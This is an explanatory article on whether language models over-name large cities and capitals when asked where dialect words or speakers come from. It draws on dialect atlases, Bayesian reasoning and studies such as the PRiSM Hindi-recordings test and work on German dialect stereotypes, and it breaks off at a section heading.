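# Big-city bias in language models' answers about dialects and places of origin

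## Dialects, language models and questions about where a word comes from

People often ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, place-of-origin questions, such as which town a word comes from, where a way of speaking belongs, or where the person in a recording grew up. Big-city bias is a tendency to answer these questions with large cities more often than the correct answers warrant. A model with this bias might name the national capital as the home of a word that people use only around one provincial town. Few researchers have tested for the bias directly at the level of cities, though one test found that models tend to place recorded Hindi speech in New Delhi. Judging whether such an answer is wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with, which is harder to establish for dialects than it may seem.

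### Dialects, accents and regional expressions

A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region, differing from other varieties in words, grammar or pronunciation. Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *ALBA*, a set of test questions on European Portuguese, borrow a shorter definition from the linguist David Crystal, "a way of talking that belongs to a particular part of a country". Many linguists use the word more broadly. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, apply it to any variety defined by who its speakers are, so class and ethnicity count as well as region. The regional sense is the one that matters for questions about place.

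An accent is narrower than a dialect because it covers only pronunciation. A regional expression is a word or phrase that people use mainly in one part of a language's territory.

The dialect of Saarbrücken, a city in south-west Germany, differs from Standard German in vocabulary and grammar as well as accent. In *Saar-Voice*, Oberkircher, Alabi and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of recordings they made of it. A potato is *Kartoffel* in Standard German and *Grumbier* in Saarbrücken, and the local word for a pavement, *Troddwaa*, comes from the French *trottoir*. "A nice surprise" is *eine schöne Überraschung* in Standard German and *e scheeni Iwwerraschung* in the dialect, with a different article and a different adjective ending.

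Saarbrücken is the capital of the state of Saarland, and Germans call the speech of the whole state *Saarländisch*. The label is imprecise, because the state contains parts of two dialect areas, Rhine Franconian and Moselle Franconian. The line between people who say *das* and people who say *dat* runs through Saarland and into the neighbouring state. The nine speakers whom Oberkircher and colleagues recorded gave five different names for their own dialect. *Variationist* (2024), a paper on software for studying such differences, points out that Italy's local varieties also cross administrative borders and that each region has several of them.

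Linguists call a line like the one between *das* and *dat* an isogloss. In reality the boundary is usually a belt of country in which one form becomes rarer and the other more common, and the belts for different words seldom coincide. Burridge and Vaux (2026), in *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps*, cite measured widths of 20 to 70 kilometres for such belts. Their own maps cover the mainland United States and draw on the Cambridge Online Survey of World Englishes, which has close to 100,000 responses in all. One of the sharpest boundaries in the country, between *sneakers* and *tennis shoes*, runs roughly from Washington to Cleveland, and they estimate that even this one is about 80 kilometres wide.

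Burridge and Vaux also asked why such regions last when so many people move house. In a simulation that started from the map for 1950, migration and indiscriminate copying between neighbours largely wiped out the *sneakers* region by 1995. The region survived, as it did in reality, when the simulated speakers favoured whatever form was common around them. Other words did shift, such as *roly-poly*, a name for the woodlouse, which spread from the South and the southern Midwest until it dominated the whole country. A correct answer about one generation of speakers can therefore be out of date for the next.

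### How linguists find where a form belongs

The oldest method is to ask many people the same questions. According to a history of the field in the magazine Humanities (2011), the German linguist Georg Wenker posted forty passages of literary German to some 50,000 schoolteachers in 1876 and asked them to translate the passages into the local dialect. He received 44,251 replies and in 1881 published some of the results as the first linguistic atlas, a set of maps showing which form people use at each place surveyed. For the French atlas of 1902 to 1910, Jules Gilliéron and Edmond Edmont wrote a questionnaire of nearly 2,000 items, which Edmont took around France by bicycle.

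A dialect atlas depends as much on who is recorded as on what they are asked. Atlas-makers traditionally recorded non-mobile, older, rural men, whom *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English, calls NORM speakers. These men tend to preserve local forms, so an atlas based on them is a good guide to traditional village speech but a poorer one to how young people talk in town.

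The main reference work for American English is the *Dictionary of American Regional English*, or DARE. Between 1965 and 1970 its fieldworkers interviewed nearly 3,000 people in 1,002 communities, according to Recollection Wisconsin's *Fieldwork Recordings*. Their questionnaire had 1,847 open-ended questions. The fieldworkers described a thing and let people supply the word, while earlier American surveys had mostly looked for alternatives that linguists already knew about, such as *bucket* and *pail*. One question in the *DARE Data Summary* is what townspeople call the strip of grass and trees between the sidewalk and the curb. Of the eleven answers listed from a small survey in 2013 and 2014, four are *boulevard*, two are *terrace* and one is *devil's strip*.

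The editors combined the interviews with quotations from diaries, regional novels and small-town newspapers, starting each entry with the earliest use they could find. Readers can therefore check the dates and places of the evidence for a word. Frederic Cassidy, the founding editor, treated a dense cluster of answers as the core of a word's area and its edges as gradual, so he avoided isoglosses. *Bank barn*, for a barn built into a hillside, is labeled "chiefly" followed by five states, including Indiana, where only five people supplied the word.

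### One expression, three questions

*Devil strip*, which appeared once among those eleven answers, is a useful test case because so many people have tried to locate it. It also shows how easily people confuse three questions: where people use an expression now, where it arose, and where a particular person who uses it is from.

According to A Way with Words' *Devil Strip*, a segment of a radio programme about language, people once used the term in Buffalo, Toronto and Montreal too, but it now survives almost exclusively in Akron, a city in north-east Ohio. A reader's comment under A Way with Words' *hell strip* quotes DARE's label for it as "chiefly northeast Ohio". Clements's *Berm* (2011), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that people in Cleveland, only 20 miles from Akron, have never heard of it and say *tree lawn*. Usage is mixed in Youngstown, to the east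 of Akron. Bob on Books' *Growing Up in Working Class Youngstown* (2023) describes *devil strip* as the term its writer grew up with there, but one reader raised in the same city and another from nearby Niles replied that they had never come across it.

The earliest use of *devil strip* that Bob on Books cites is from Cleveland in 1883, followed by one from Toronto in 1887, both referring to the gap between two streetcar tracks. The grass verge sense first appears in a 1912 newspaper from Athens, a town in south-east Ohio. Its editor remarked that Athens had no double tracks yet but still had a devil's strip, meaning the weedy ground between sidewalk and street. Bob on Books is a blog that partly retells an Akron newspaper article, and an earliest known quotation shows only that a word existed by then. In A Way with Words' other *Devil Strip* segment, the presenters say that nobody knows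 where the name came from. Clements derives it from *devil's lane*, the no man's land between two farmers' fences.

The best-known story about *devil strip* is a kidnapping case that the linguist Roger Shuy describes in *Crime Solvers' Tool Kit*. A ransom note told the parents of an abducted child to leave the money in a trash can on the devil strip at a certain street corner. The writer misspelled *cops* and *can* but spelled *precious* and *diaper* correctly, which suggested an educated person pretending to be uneducated, and *devil strip* suggested someone from Akron. The police had one well-educated man from Akron on their list of suspects, and he confessed. Michigan Public (2025) places the kidnapping in Illinois, so the note turned up far from where its writer had learned to talk. Shuy says he changed some names and places in his cases for confidentiality, and the story is better as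 an illustration of the reasoning than as proof that it works.

Because people move, a word is a less reliable guide to where someone comes from, and an address is a less reliable guide to their dialect. Burridge and Vaux use figures showing that about 6 per cent of Americans moved to another county each year between 1950 and 2000. Their survey therefore asked people where they had acquired their way of speaking. The caller who told the radio presenters about Akron's devil strips was phoning from Kentucky. Clements has known the term since he moved to Akron in 1971, but he grew up in Virginia and North Carolina.

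So "Cleveland" is a poor answer to where people say *devil strip* today and the wrong one for the writer of the ransom note, but it is the earliest place on record for the streetcar sense. Akron, north-east Ohio and the United States are all correct for present use, but only Akron helps someone who asked for a town. For the streetcar sense, even the country is somewhat uncertain, because the records from Cleveland and Toronto are four years apart. A test that scores answers by country cannot show whether a model would have picked Akron or Cleveland.

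### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces an answer by predicting text. Developers split an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, a training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the tokens that came next receive a higher probability. Training on sentences that mention both devil strips and Akron makes the model more likely to produce "Akron" when the phrase comes up again. The model has no separate table of words and towns. A dialect atlas can affect what the model has learned only if the training text included the atlas or something based on it.

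When a user asks a question, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the question and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a name with more than one token is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If "New" has a probability of 0.5 and "Delhi" has a probability of 0.8 after "New", then "New Delhi" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

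Software then has to pick one continuation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model asked for the home of *devil strip* gives Cleveland a probability of 0.4, Akron 0.3, Youngstown 0.2 and Canton 0.1. If the software always takes the most likely name, every user gets Cleveland. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, four users in ten get Cleveland and three get Akron. A setting called temperature, written *T*, allows something in between. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. With *T* at 0.5, Cleveland's share rises to 53 per cent, Akron's stays at 30 and Canton's drops to 3. A modest lead in the model's probabilities can therefore become a large one in the answers people see.

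After this first stage, a model only continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, then reward the kinds of answer that human raters or automatic graders prefer. ChatGPT was first built this way from a base model called GPT-3.5, and Grieve and colleagues remark that the dialogue it models is much less diverse than everyday English conversation. The later training shifts the model's probabilities again and, depending on what the graders reward, may make it more likely to name one town or to say that the evidence fits several. Many current models also write out intermediate steps or search the web before they reply, and they predict the final answer partly from that material.

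An audio language model takes recorded speech as input and answers in text. In a common design, a component called an encoder converts short stretches of sound into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. The model still produces its answer token by token, but it can draw on evidence that text lacks. Writing preserves words and grammar but loses most of the pronunciation. Dialect spelling recovers a little of it, though unreliably. People in Saarbrücken, for example, write their word for a newspaper as *Zeidung*, *Tseidung* or *Dsaidung*. A recording keeps the vowels and the melody of the voice, so an audio model could in principle identify where a speaker comes from even when they read out a sentence in the standard language. If a system first transcribes the speech and passes only the transcript to a language model, the model doesn't receive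 most of that evidence.

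## When naming the capital is a mistake and when it is a reasonable guess

Suppose someone types a sentence in plain Standard Hungarian and asks a language model to guess where they grew up. The sentence holds almost no evidence about place, so Budapest is the best guess, because no other Hungarian-speaking city is nearly as large. If the sentence contains a word that people use mainly around one southern town, Budapest is a much weaker guess, and a model that names it anyway has probably ignored the word.

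The prior is the probability that a guesser gives each place before considering the evidence in the question. Here it favours Budapest. A default answer is the place a model names when the evidence does not determine the answer, or when the model fails to use it. Budapest could be the default answer to both versions of the question, but only the version with the southern word gave the model a better basis for answering than the prior.

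Big-city bias is a pattern across many answers, so one wrong "Budapest" does not establish it. Errors in both directions are normal. The sign of bias is that a model answers "Budapest" when the correct answer is a small town much more often than it makes the opposite error.

### Weighing a word against the size of a place

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine a prior with evidence. Suppose a country's capital has 50 per cent of the speakers, and the rest are spread evenly over ten regions. In one region, 60 per cent of people use a certain word. In the capital 2 per cent use it, and nobody uses it anywhere else. If a stranger uses the word, the probability that they are from a given place is that place's share of speakers times the share of its people who use the word, divided by the sum of these products for all places.

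| Place | Share of speakers | Share who use the word | Product | Probability after hearing the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 50% | 2% | 1% | 25% |
| The region with the word | 5% | 60% | 3% | 75% |
| The other nine regions | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The capital has ten times as many people as the region, but the word is thirty times as common in the region. Out of every 1,000 speakers in the country, 10 live in the capital and use the word, and 30 live in the region and use it. Guessing the region for someone who uses the word is therefore right three times in four.

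If 6 per cent of people in the capital used the word, the stranger would be equally likely to come from either place, and above 6 per cent the capital would be the better guess. The word would still be characteristic of the region, where it would be almost ten times as common. A model should compare only the rates of use when asked where people mainly say the word, but should also account for population when asked where a particular speaker comes from.

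Language models do not do this calculation unless prompted, but it is a standard for judging their answers. A model can fall short by failing to take the word into account, which leaves the capital ahead by ten to one. It can also weigh the word correctly but start from a prior that favours the capital too much, for instance because its training text mentions the capital more than the number of speakers justifies.

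A reasonable guess can still cause problems when a model repeats it. In the imaginary country, the capital is the best single answer when there are no clues, and a model that always gives it will be right half the time. But it will never name any of the ten regions, so its answers will leave out half the country. A better reply would give the capital as the most likely place and add that the evidence fits many others.

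### Speakers, places or questions

Whether a model's default answers are biased depends on what they are compared with. Suppose a model has no useful clues and names the capital of the imaginary country in 30 per cent of its answers. That is too rarely if the answers should match the share of speakers, since the capital has half of them. It is more than three times too often if the model should name all eleven places equally, which would give each 9 per cent of the answers. The answers can also be compared with the questions that people really ask. If the capital is the correct answer to 30 per cent of those, the model names it at the right rate, though it may still name it in response to the wrong questions.

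Researchers who study how well language technology serves different languages face a similar choice between counting people and counting languages. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) scores technology both ways. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), which concerns the languages of India, explains that a single setting, τ, moves between the two. Each language's weight is its number of speakers raised to the power τ. A language with ten times as many speakers as another therefore counts ten times as much when τ is 1, about 3.2 times as much when it is 0.5, and the same when it is 0. The Indian study sets τ at 1 to measure the benefit to all speakers. Someone who wants to know whether a model can recognise small dialects has good reason to choose 0.

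The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on whether a model is biased. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. The questions didn't name a country. The baseline gave an equal share to every country where people speak the language, adjusted for answers that several countries have in common. By this measure, models answering in Spanish gave answers that fit Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States too often, and answers that fit Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely.

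Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the models as favouring populous countries, and the correlation with the logarithm of population was fairly strong, at 0.64. But the effect was small. On a scale where 1 means an equal share, a country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher. If the answers had followed the number of speakers, its share would have been ten times as large. Relative to the number of speakers, the same answers therefore favour small countries. These results illustrate how the choice of baseline can change which countries appear favoured, but they concern countries and facts such as phone numbers, so they are not evidence about capitals or dialects.

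Place-of-origin questions usually have a correct answer, so how often a model should name the capital depends on the mix of questions in the test. The capital is correct for one question in eleven if the test's makers take one expression from every region, and for about half if they sample speakers at random. Among real users' questions, the capital could be the right answer less often than its population suggests, because people probably ask more often about words they find strange, and many already know the capital's words from television and the press. A developer would need records of real questions to find out.

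### What models rate as a typical city

Models can lean towards large cities even when no place is named. In *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (August 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured the "Default City", the kind of city a model treats as typical when a question mentions only "a city". They sampled 2,000 urban centres from a global database of about 11,400 and removed the names and locations. They then showed each model one kind of measurement at a time, such as a centre's population or road density, and asked it to rate, with a digit from 1 to 7, how typical such a city would be of what people generally mean by a city. The score was the average of the seven possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

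Liu and colleagues repeated this for 40 indicators and ten open models, which anyone can download. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Across the ten models combined, the 20 per cent of cities rated most typical had a median population of about 0.50 million, compared with 0.11 million for all urban centres. Most models were close to the combined figure, but for a small DeepSeek model it was 0.07 million, below the median for all centres. National capitals were rare among the most typical cities, at 3.1 per cent, though this was about three times their 1.0 per cent share of all centres. Philadelphia and San Antonio had the highest-scoring profiles overall, followed by Vienna, Sofia and Budapest.

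Liu and colleagues measured typicality in three ways. City-count typicality counts every urban centre equally, resident-weighted typicality weights each centre by its population, and region-balanced typicality gives each part of the world equal weight. The comparison of 0.50 million with 0.11 million uses the city count. Most urban centres are small, but the median urban resident lives in a larger place than the median centre, so 0.50 million would look less inflated under resident weighting. The main pattern was the same under all three measures. Models broadly favoured cities with more built-up land, faster population growth and more mapped infrastructure.

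The pattern also held in a separate sample of 512 cities, where 285 of 291 differences pointed the same way as before. City size explains much of the pattern. When Liu and colleagues compared only cities of similar population in the same part of the world, the differences shrank by a median of 38 per cent, though none reversed. The ratings of how typical a city is may also reflect how pleasant it is. Both could be measured reliably in only 16 of 60 comparisons, but in those, a model's ranking of cities by typicality was almost identical to its ranking by how desirable they were to live in.

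Liu and colleagues provide evidence about cities, which is rare in this field, but they did not ask models where a word, a voice or a person came from. A model that rates a city of half a million people as typical might still place a dialect word correctly. The results make it plausible that models start out favouring larger cities, but give much weaker support for the idea that they favour capitals.

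### When a big city is the right answer

Capitals have their own dialects, so naming the capital is sometimes correct. Many Viennese expressions are not used even in Lower Austria, the state that surrounds Vienna, and a model that answered "Lower Austria" for one of them would be wrong. According to *8 foods whose names Germans can't agree on*, an article from Germany's international broadcaster DW, a bread roll is a *Schrippe* in Berlin, a *Wecken* in Swabia and a *Semmel* in southern Germany. A model that always avoided capitals would get *Schrippe* wrong. A model that relied on names could get *Berliner* wrong, because according to the same article the word means a jam doughnut in northern and western Germany and in Switzerland, while people in Berlin generally call it a *Pfannkuchen*.

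Some words start in a large city and spread. In 1872 the linguist Johannes Schmidt compared a new form to a wave that moves outward from a centre and reaches the nearest communities first. As *Language, Place, and Social Media* explains, later research found that new forms often skip the countryside between cities, and in 1971 Peter Trudgill proposed a gravity model to explain this. The reasoning, as *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media* (2012) summarises it, is that people from two cities are more likely to meet if the cities are large and close together, so new words should travel between large cities first. In a related model, the cascade, they pass from the largest city to the next largest, and so on down.

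If these models are right, a large city is a better guess for the origin of a recent slang word than of an old farming term. The models describe only a tendency, however. *Roly-poly*, for example, spread from the South rather than from New York or Chicago.

Whether "Berlin" is the right answer can depend on the question. Berliners once spoke a Low German dialect, like people in the surrounding countryside. Migrants from Saxony and Silesia changed the city's speech, and the new variety then spread from Berlin into the surrounding state of Brandenburg. Someone who hears a form from this variety in a Brandenburg village today could correctly answer "Brandenburg" if asked where people use it and "Berlin" if asked where it spread from. If asked where it first arose, the right answer might be "Saxony".

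People also use a city's name as shorthand for a region. Many Japanese people from elsewhere think of the Kansai dialect, which covers Kyoto, Kobe and a wide area around them, as the speech of Osaka, because Osaka is the region's largest city and its speakers have had the most media exposure. If a model answers "Osaka" for a speaker from Kyoto, it has the right region and the wrong city. That is an error if the question asked for the city but not if it asked for the region, so the people designing a test need to decide which they are asking for before anyone sees the answers. A follow-up question that asks specifically for the town would help to show whether "Osaka" stood for the region.

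Lastly, people may use the same word in many places. They say *Semmel* in Bavaria and in most of Austria, so Munich and Vienna are both correct but incomplete answers to where the word is used. When the question is where a speaker comes from, and people use the word equally often throughout its area, Bayes' rule makes the largest city in that area the best single guess. This is because hearing the word rules out places outside the area but doesn't help distinguish between those inside, which leaves only their populations to go on. Vienna is therefore a reasonable guess for a *Semmel* speaker, but Berlin is not, because it lies outside the area.

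### Prejudice against dialect speakers is a separate fault

A model can misplace dialect speakers, attach bad qualities to them, or do both. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, from Low German and North Frisian in the north to Bavarian and Alemannic in the south. They paired 50 Wikipedia articles in each dialect with Standard German translations, which a native speaker corrected.

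Each prompt described two writers, one using the dialect and the other the standard language. In some prompts the model saw a passage by each writer, and in others it only read that one "writes in Bavarian German dialect" or similar. In an association task, the model had to assign adjectives such as *rural*, *urban*, *educated* and *sloppy* to one writer or the other. In a decision task, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, who should look for a home among skyscrapers and who among open fields, or who should apply for work as a psychiatrist and who as a farmworker.

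Almost every combination of model, trait and task showed a significant stereotype. When the prompt named the dialect, the largest Qwen 2.5 model made the stereotyped choice about country and city in about 19 of 20 decisions. Given only the passages, GPT-5 Mini did so in about 9 of 10. Naming the dialect usually had a stronger effect than showing text written in it, and larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. To check whether the models were simply reacting to odd spelling, Bui and colleagues added random errors to the Standard German passages. In every model, dialect produced a stronger link with *rural* than the errors did.

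The prompts forced a choice between the two writers, which can exaggerate a slight preference. When Bui and colleagues let most of the models answer "none" or "both", the bias shrank, but nearly all of it remained significant. In Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's summary of the work, *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), Katharina von der Wense, one of the researchers, attributes the associations to assumptions in the models' training data.

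The link between German dialects and the countryside is partly true, since the dialects do have proportionally more speakers outside the cities. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to separate fact from prejudice here. It divides bias tests into descriptive tests, which ask about the world as it is, normative tests, which depend on a value such as equal treatment in hiring, and correlation tests, which don't make clear whether they are descriptive or normative. Whether more people speak Bavarian in villages than in cities is a descriptive question, and "yes" may be correct, but whether a Bavarian speaker should apply for farm work is a normative question.

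Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring all differences between groups. That approach would fail on place-of-origin questions, which are descriptive and have different correct answers for different dialects.

A model can link a dialect with the countryside and still name a city as its home, because both answers can come from the same probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model asked where a Bavarian speaker lives spreads 70 per cent of its probability evenly over 350 villages, gives Munich 15 per cent, and divides the remaining 15 among various other towns. If asked to choose between country and city, it should answer "country", by 70 to 30. If asked for one place, it should answer "Munich", which is 75 times as likely as any single village, although that answer would be wrong 85 per cent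 of the time.

Names may add to the effect. Ripuarian dialects are spoken in many towns and villages in the Rhineland, but the best known is Kölsch, the dialect of Cologne. Writers who mention Ripuarian probably mention Cologne more often than any village, even if they also describe dialect speakers as country people. This is only a possible explanation, because Bui and colleagues measured the traits that models assign to writers and did not ask where any of the dialects came from.

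### What a wrong place costs

The immediate harm of a wrong attribution is that it misinforms the reader. Someone who is told that *devil strip* is a Cleveland word comes away with a false belief about how people in Cleveland speak today. Such errors matter when people act on them, even without any wider harm. If the police had relied on the same answer in the ransom-note case, they would have looked for a suspect in the wrong city.

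The wider harm is that small places disappear from view. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "cultural erasure" from media studies to describe two ways this can happen: omission, where a community does not appear at all, and simplification, where it appears only as a caricature.

To see which regions a model leaves out, researchers asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, for travel advice with prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" The 280 responses never mentioned 8 of the world's 22 regions, including West, East and Central Africa. All of the model's recommendations in Northern Europe were for London, and 94 per cent of those in Western Europe were for Paris, though each city has less than 10 per cent of its region's population.

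In the test for simplification, an older model, PaLM, described 50 cities, and people marked the themes in 2,500 descriptions. Culture came up more often in descriptions of European and North American cities, and the economy more often in those of African ones.

In the city-level travel results, the models strongly favour two capitals. These answers can't be counted as errors, because the question has no correct answer and London is a reasonable suggestion for an art lover. Population may also be the wrong basis for judging a recommendation about museums. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may answer differently.

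Qadri and colleagues measured what the models wrote but not its effects. They argue that such output could further marginalise under-represented cultures, deepen digital inequality and affect how people treat the groups concerned. Their argument draws on research into newspapers, film and television, and it is plausible for dialects too. If models keep attributing words from elsewhere to a capital, some of those answers will end up on web pages, where later models may train on them. Showing that this harms a community would require tracing its effect on what people believe or do.

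There is firmer evidence that other people's prejudice harms dialect speakers. Bui and colleagues cite research in which dialect speakers in Germany earned less than speakers of the standard language and were at a disadvantage when applying for jobs. Those studies did not involve language models.

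## Where models place dialect speech and dialect text

The most direct evidence that language models place dialect speakers in a capital comes from recordings of Hindi. Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered it for PRiSM, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for phone recognition. A phone recogniser transcribes the individual sounds of speech, called phones, in phonetic symbols. Its transcript of the English word *tell* can differ between a Scottish and an American speaker, although the spelling is the same. PRiSM mostly measures how accurate such transcripts are and how useful they are for other tasks, such as detecting speech disorders in children or working out where a Hindi speaker comes from.

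### Hindi recordings placed in New Delhi

The recordings come from Vaani, a collection of speech from across India. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled twelve states and territories of the Hindi belt, roughly the part of northern and central India where Hindi and its close relatives are the main languages. They kept only postcodes with more than 450 clips and treated the average coordinates of each postcode as the correct answer. This left about 26,400 clips of up to 20 seconds, with 3,985 of them used for the test. The totals imply that the clips came from between 30 and 58 places, spread over 1,478 kilometres from east to west and 1,703 from north to south.

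The test used two audio language models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Omni. The prompt told each model that it was an expert dialectologist and asked it to predict the speaker's location "from dialectal features". The prompt did not mention India or Hindi. It required a latitude and a longitude with no explanation, a format that gave the model no way to express uncertainty.

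Qwen3-Omni gave the coordinates of New Delhi for nearly every clip, and about 65 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers fell into three or four clusters near the city. Qwen3-Omni's hit rate was 5.3 per cent and Gemini's was 6.5 per cent. A baseline that always named the most common place in the data would have scored 3.3 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues call both models' performance close to chance. Qwen3-Omni's two-point lead over the baseline can hardly reflect skill, since it gave almost the same answer for every clip.

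The finding for Gemini is a little less clear than the one for Qwen3-Omni, because the 65 per cent figure covers clusters "near" New Delhi, which may include towns in neighbouring states as well as the capital itself. Some of those states begin within a short drive of the city centre.

Delhi is also by far the largest city in the region, so it is a sensible guess when the only thing known about a speaker is that they speak Hindi. The repeated answer is a fault only if the recordings contain evidence that the model failed to use.

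Even if they do, the result does not show why the answers lean towards Delhi. Delhi is the national capital and the largest city in the Hindi belt, and standard Hindi grew out of the speech of the surrounding area. Bharadwaj and colleagues favour the last kind of explanation, that models are biased towards dialects with more data. Running the same test in Turkey or Brazil, where the capital is not the largest city, would help to separate these possibilities.

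### What a small classifier can find in the same recordings

Bharadwaj and colleagues used probes to measure how much the clips reveal about place. They had a system transcribe every clip into phonetic symbols, then trained a small neural network on 19,780 transcripts with known locations. The network reads a transcript symbol by symbol, without the audio, and outputs a point on the globe. The researchers repeated this for seven specialised phone recognisers and for the two audio language models, which they prompted for phonetic transcripts.

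| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Always naming the most common place | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, asked for the location | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for the location | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni, with examples in the prompt | 7.1–7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with examples in the prompt | 8.6% |
| Probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash's transcripts | 33.2% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Omni's transcripts | 34.7% |
| Probes on specialised recognisers' transcripts | 42.9–45.7% |

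A small network found the right place one time in three from Gemini 2.5 Flash's transcripts of the clips, while Gemini itself named the right place about one time in fifteen. The gap is slightly larger for Qwen3-Omni.

The transcript probes missed the correct location by 146 kilometres on average, in a region about ten times as wide. Bharadwaj and colleagues had expected a larger error, because a phonetic transcript omits the melody of the voice, which often helps people tell dialects apart. Probes trained on the systems' internal states could in principle use that melody, but their average error was 253 kilometres. The transcript probes may have done better because they process the sounds in order, so they can detect sequences that are common in one dialect and rare in another.

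One such sequence is a doubled consonant. Speakers of Bangru, a dialect of Haryanvi from the state of Haryana, tend to double consonants that other speakers pronounce once. The English loanword *cooler* sounds something like *kullar*, and *rakha*, the word for "kept", gets a double *k*. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced which symbols had moved the probe's prediction towards the correct location for a clip containing both words, and one of the doubled consonants was among them.

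Evidence that speech carries regional information also comes from other languages. *Voxlect* (2025) describes classifiers trained on more than two million recordings from 30 sources to recognise dialects and regional languages. Dialects from neighbouring areas resembled each other, which makes strict classification difficult but would be expected if the classifiers were responding to geography. The classifiers choose among dialect labels, so their success does not show how precisely a speaker's town can be identified from a recording.

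Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that audio language models lack phonetic perception, but their table supports only the claim that the two models missed some phonetic detail. The models' transcripts were less useful than those of the specialised recognisers, but still contained far more information about place than the models' direct answers. The bigger loss therefore seems to occur between the sounds and the answer. A model could have the phonetic detail and still lack the knowledge that a doubled *k* points to Haryana.

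### How fair the comparison is

One objection to comparing the probes with the audio models is that only the probes were trained on located examples. They had thousands of these, including well over 300 clips from each place. A probe therefore learns which places are in the data, while a model asked for coordinates could put the speaker anywhere on Earth.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also split the data in a way that favours the probes. They divided the clips within each postcode, so every place in the test set also appears in the training set. The procedure they describe does not keep one speaker's clips together. If the same person appears in both sets, a probe could score by relying on that person's habits, or on a subject that people in one place often talked about. The researchers also warn that transcript probes can pick up irrelevant patterns, such as transcript length. The figure of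 about 45 per cent therefore probably overstates how often dialect alone would locate a new speaker. A test on places absent from the training set would give a better estimate.

A further experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues made the comparison somewhat fairer by putting solved examples in the prompt. With one example for each place, Gemini's hit rate rose from 6.5 to 8.6 per cent. Qwen3-Omni's rose from 5.3 to about 7 per cent, almost regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. A few dozen examples cannot replace nearly 20,000, but they do indicate that the speakers are Indian and come from many places besides the capital. The small improvement suggests that a vague prompt was not the main problem.

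In another part of PRiSM, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better without training than the trained probes did. Systems listened to conversations in English and assigned each speaker to one of 13 accent groups, based mostly on the speaker's first language. Gemini's F1 score was 32.7, and the best trained probe's was about 25. An F1 score is high only if a system finds most members of a group and is usually right when it names that group. Gemini also told 24 languages apart with a score of 91.5. So Gemini can use sound, but it may have trouble with fine differences within a language whose dialects offer less material to learn from, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

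Gemini also had a default answer in the accent task: the Romance group, made up mainly of Spanish, Italian and Portuguese speakers. It assigned 28.5 per cent of South Asian accents and 25.8 per cent of Slavic and Balkan accents to this group. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its score fell from 32.7 to 24.9, and additional groups began to attract wrong answers. In 65 per cent of the cases where it wrongly chose the Romance group, it cited "syllable-timed rhythm", meaning that each syllable takes about the same time. Many unrelated languages share that trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues report this result only for English accents, so it does not establish that reasoning would also increase New Delhi answers.

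Together, the probes are good evidence that the clips contain information about place, but they are a poor guide to the score that an untrained model should reach. No human listeners took the Hindi test, so it is also unclear how well a person from the region would do. The objection does not affect the finding that Qwen3-Omni's answers hardly varied. A model that made even rough use of the evidence would spread its answers over the Hindi belt, with some in Rajasthan and others in Bihar, though many would still be wrong.

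### Newer models on recordings from around the world

Newer audio models do better on a broader task. In *The Sonar Moment*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,444 recordings from 72 countries and territories, which volunteers had uploaded to a sound map called Aporee. About half contain speech, and the rest contain sounds such as birdsong, trains and waves.

Gemini 3 Pro, a later and larger model than the one in the Hindi test, named the right country for 51 per cent of the recordings and the right city for 11 per cent. The figures were 39 and 7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 25 and 2 per cent for Qwen3-Omni. Every model did better on recordings that contained speech. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 1,548 kilometres with speech and 3,727 kilometres without it.

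These scores are weak evidence of how well models place dialects. In a worldwide test, recognising Polish speech rules out most of the world, and a call to prayer or a species of gull can narrow the location further. The choice of recordings may also have favoured Google's models, because Zhang and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 model's answers and written reasoning to decide which kinds of sound make a recording possible to locate.

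In their error analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that weaker open models often misidentified the language, while Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes came increasingly from committing to a single clue and giving too little weight to the others. Models also named some continents and regions too often. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers were capitals or large cities, so their results cannot show whether Gemini 3 Pro still has the pattern seen in the Hindi test.

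### English from nine countries

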